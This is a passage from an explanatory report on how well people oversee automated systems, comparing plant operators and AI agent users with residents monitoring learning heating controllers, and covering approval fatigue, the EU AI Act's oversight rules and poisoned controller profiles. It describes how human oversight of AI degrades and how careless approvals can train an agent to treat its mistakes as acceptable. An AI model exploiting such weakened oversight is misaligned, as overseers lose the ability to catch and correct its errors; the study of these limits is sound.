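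The operator also has no good way to check the computer's decisions, because the plant uses a computer to weigh more information, faster and more exactly, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge points out that even this may be impossible if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Operators must also take over when conditions are abnormal, but those who rarely control the plant by hand become slower and clumsier at it. They also need time to understand what the plant is doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training.

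She goes beyond the evidence when she cites Mackworth to say it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities. A 10% decline in accuracy does not support this, and the flight participants who only had to monitor did well for 30 minutes. Her argument about disuse does not depend on that claim.

Residents can judge more easily than plant operators whether a result is acceptable. They can't check a Bayesian regression, but they know whether the bedroom is comfortable, which is most of what a home controller is for. They also have more time. Bainbridge says people can shut down a plant by hand if the process can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. With the heating off, the average British home takes several hours to cool by 3 °C.

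Energy use is harder for residents to judge. Bainbridge described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. A backup heater can do this for a failing heat pump. She suggested that the control system should also monitor for unusual changes and that automatic systems should fail obviously. A heating controller could follow this advice by telling the resident, before the room gets cold, that the boiler now runs for 35 minutes an hour in weather that used to require 20.

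### More automation and harder recovery

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to study the effects of increasing the degree of automation. They consider the degree higher when automation takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only supplying information, or when it does more within a stage.

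In Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it weakens people's awareness of the situation and their ability to recover from a failure. A learning heating controller, which chooses its own target temperatures, is more automated than a timetable that someone enters. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that people with learning controllers will have less to do on normal days and more trouble when something breaks.

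This prediction is based on studies of other systems. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such systems is essentially unpredictable. They were discussing complex workplaces, so their objection has less force for homes, where a radiator valve and a price schedule are much simpler. A bigger problem is that participants in such experiments have a task to perform, while residents may not regard the heating as a task.

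### People who oversee AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files or making payments. Many ask the user for permission as they work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users who repeatedly approve these requests develop "approval fatigue", where they stop reading the requests closely. They also argue that agents produce more material than people can review, and that relying on an agent gives people less practice in the skills they need to check it.

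Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how many errors users catch. In some of that research, experienced software developers took shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A resident takes a similar shortcut by assuming that the heating is right because the log shows that the target was reached.

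Researchers could not tell from an approval rate alone whether users pay attention. If one of an agent's 100 requests would do harm, a user who reads every request carefully would approve 99%, only one percentage point less than a user who approves them all without reading. Interruptions are ambiguous too, since people may stop an agent because they have changed their minds. As with thermostat overrides, researchers would have to know which actions were wrong. They could, for example, insert harmful requests into a safe test system and count how many of them users refuse.

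Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' responses, careless approvals can teach it that its mistakes were acceptable. Squid learned only from overrides, so it did not treat a resident's inaction as approval. A controller that did would have the same problem. If residents put on jumpers instead of overriding it, it would gradually learn to keep the home cold.

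In a field study, Faas and colleagues examined how people experienced reviewing an AI system's log as a regular duty. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course read conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The study did not record how many of the assistant's errors the tutors found.

The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect. The researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once. A filter for choosing which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and tutors liked being able to share examples with one another. But no change to the interface removed their doubt that the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing connection between overseers' actions and the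 system's behavior.

Eight tutors on one course are too few to generalise from, but comparing them with residents who control their heating is useful. A resident who sets a higher temperature feels the result within the hour, which the tutors never could, though it is harder for the resident to tell how the change affects what the controller learns. Residents also have no weekly quota of log entries to read.

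Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight that an organisation can divide among different people: some correct individual decisions as they happen, some look for patterns over time and redesign or retrain the system, and some enforce rules and contracts. At home, the resident can usually only correct individual decisions. The manufacturer is better placed to find patterns and change the system, as when Nest traced its thermostats' flat batteries to an update. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. For example, a provider might expect residents to press a manual-mode button in response to false prices that they could not recognise.

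### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse what the system does. The duty falls first on the companies that design the system. Under another article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

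These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, the National Law Review reported that month.

An ordinary home thermostat is very unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act. AI is high-risk if it is used for certain listed purposes, or if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. The listed purposes include safety components in the supply of heating, so AI that protects a district heating network could qualify, but a thermostat that keeps one living room comfortable probably would not. A simple thermostat that follows a timetable may not count as AI at all. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so residents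 would not have a legal duty to monitor even a high-risk controller.

The requirements are still a useful standard for judging a home controller. Squid gave its residents most of the listed powers, but the price attacks showed that they were not enough. Under Article 14, overseers should also stay alert to automation bias, but according to the review of complacency, training and instructions can't prevent it.

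### Are residents better or worse placed than operators?

Residents should be worse at monitoring than the people in these studies, because they have no training, no duty to monitor and little time for it. The lack of time may matter more than the other two, since radiologists missed rare cancers despite their training and duty, and experts in other studies became complacent too. In the flight experiments, people monitored well when it was their only task, which it rarely is for residents.

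Residents have one clear advantage over operators because they live with the result. An operator has to look at a dial to learn that a tank is too cold, but a resident can feel that a room is cold without looking at the thermostat. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people generally notice sounds more reliably than visual signals, and that visual monitoring improves when people can't look away. People can likewise notice cold wherever they are looking, but this only helps with faults that change the temperature while somebody is at home.

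Living in the same home for years should help people recognise unusual behaviour, but they may also stop checking, as some Squid participants and many Nest owners did. Suppose a new owner reads the log every other evening and recognises a poisoned profile half the time. Their chance of finding it on any one evening is 25%. Two years later, they recognise it 90% of the time but read the log only one evening in 60, so the chance is 1.5%. If the evenings are independent, the chance of finding the profile within two weeks is 98% for the new owner and 19% for the experienced one.

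Two residents have more chances to notice a fault than one. If each independently has a 30% chance of noticing it, there is a 51% chance that at least one will. But if each assumes that the other is watching the heating, and their individual chances fall to 15%, the chance that at least one notices drops to 28%, slightly below the 30% for one person who knows that nobody else is checking.
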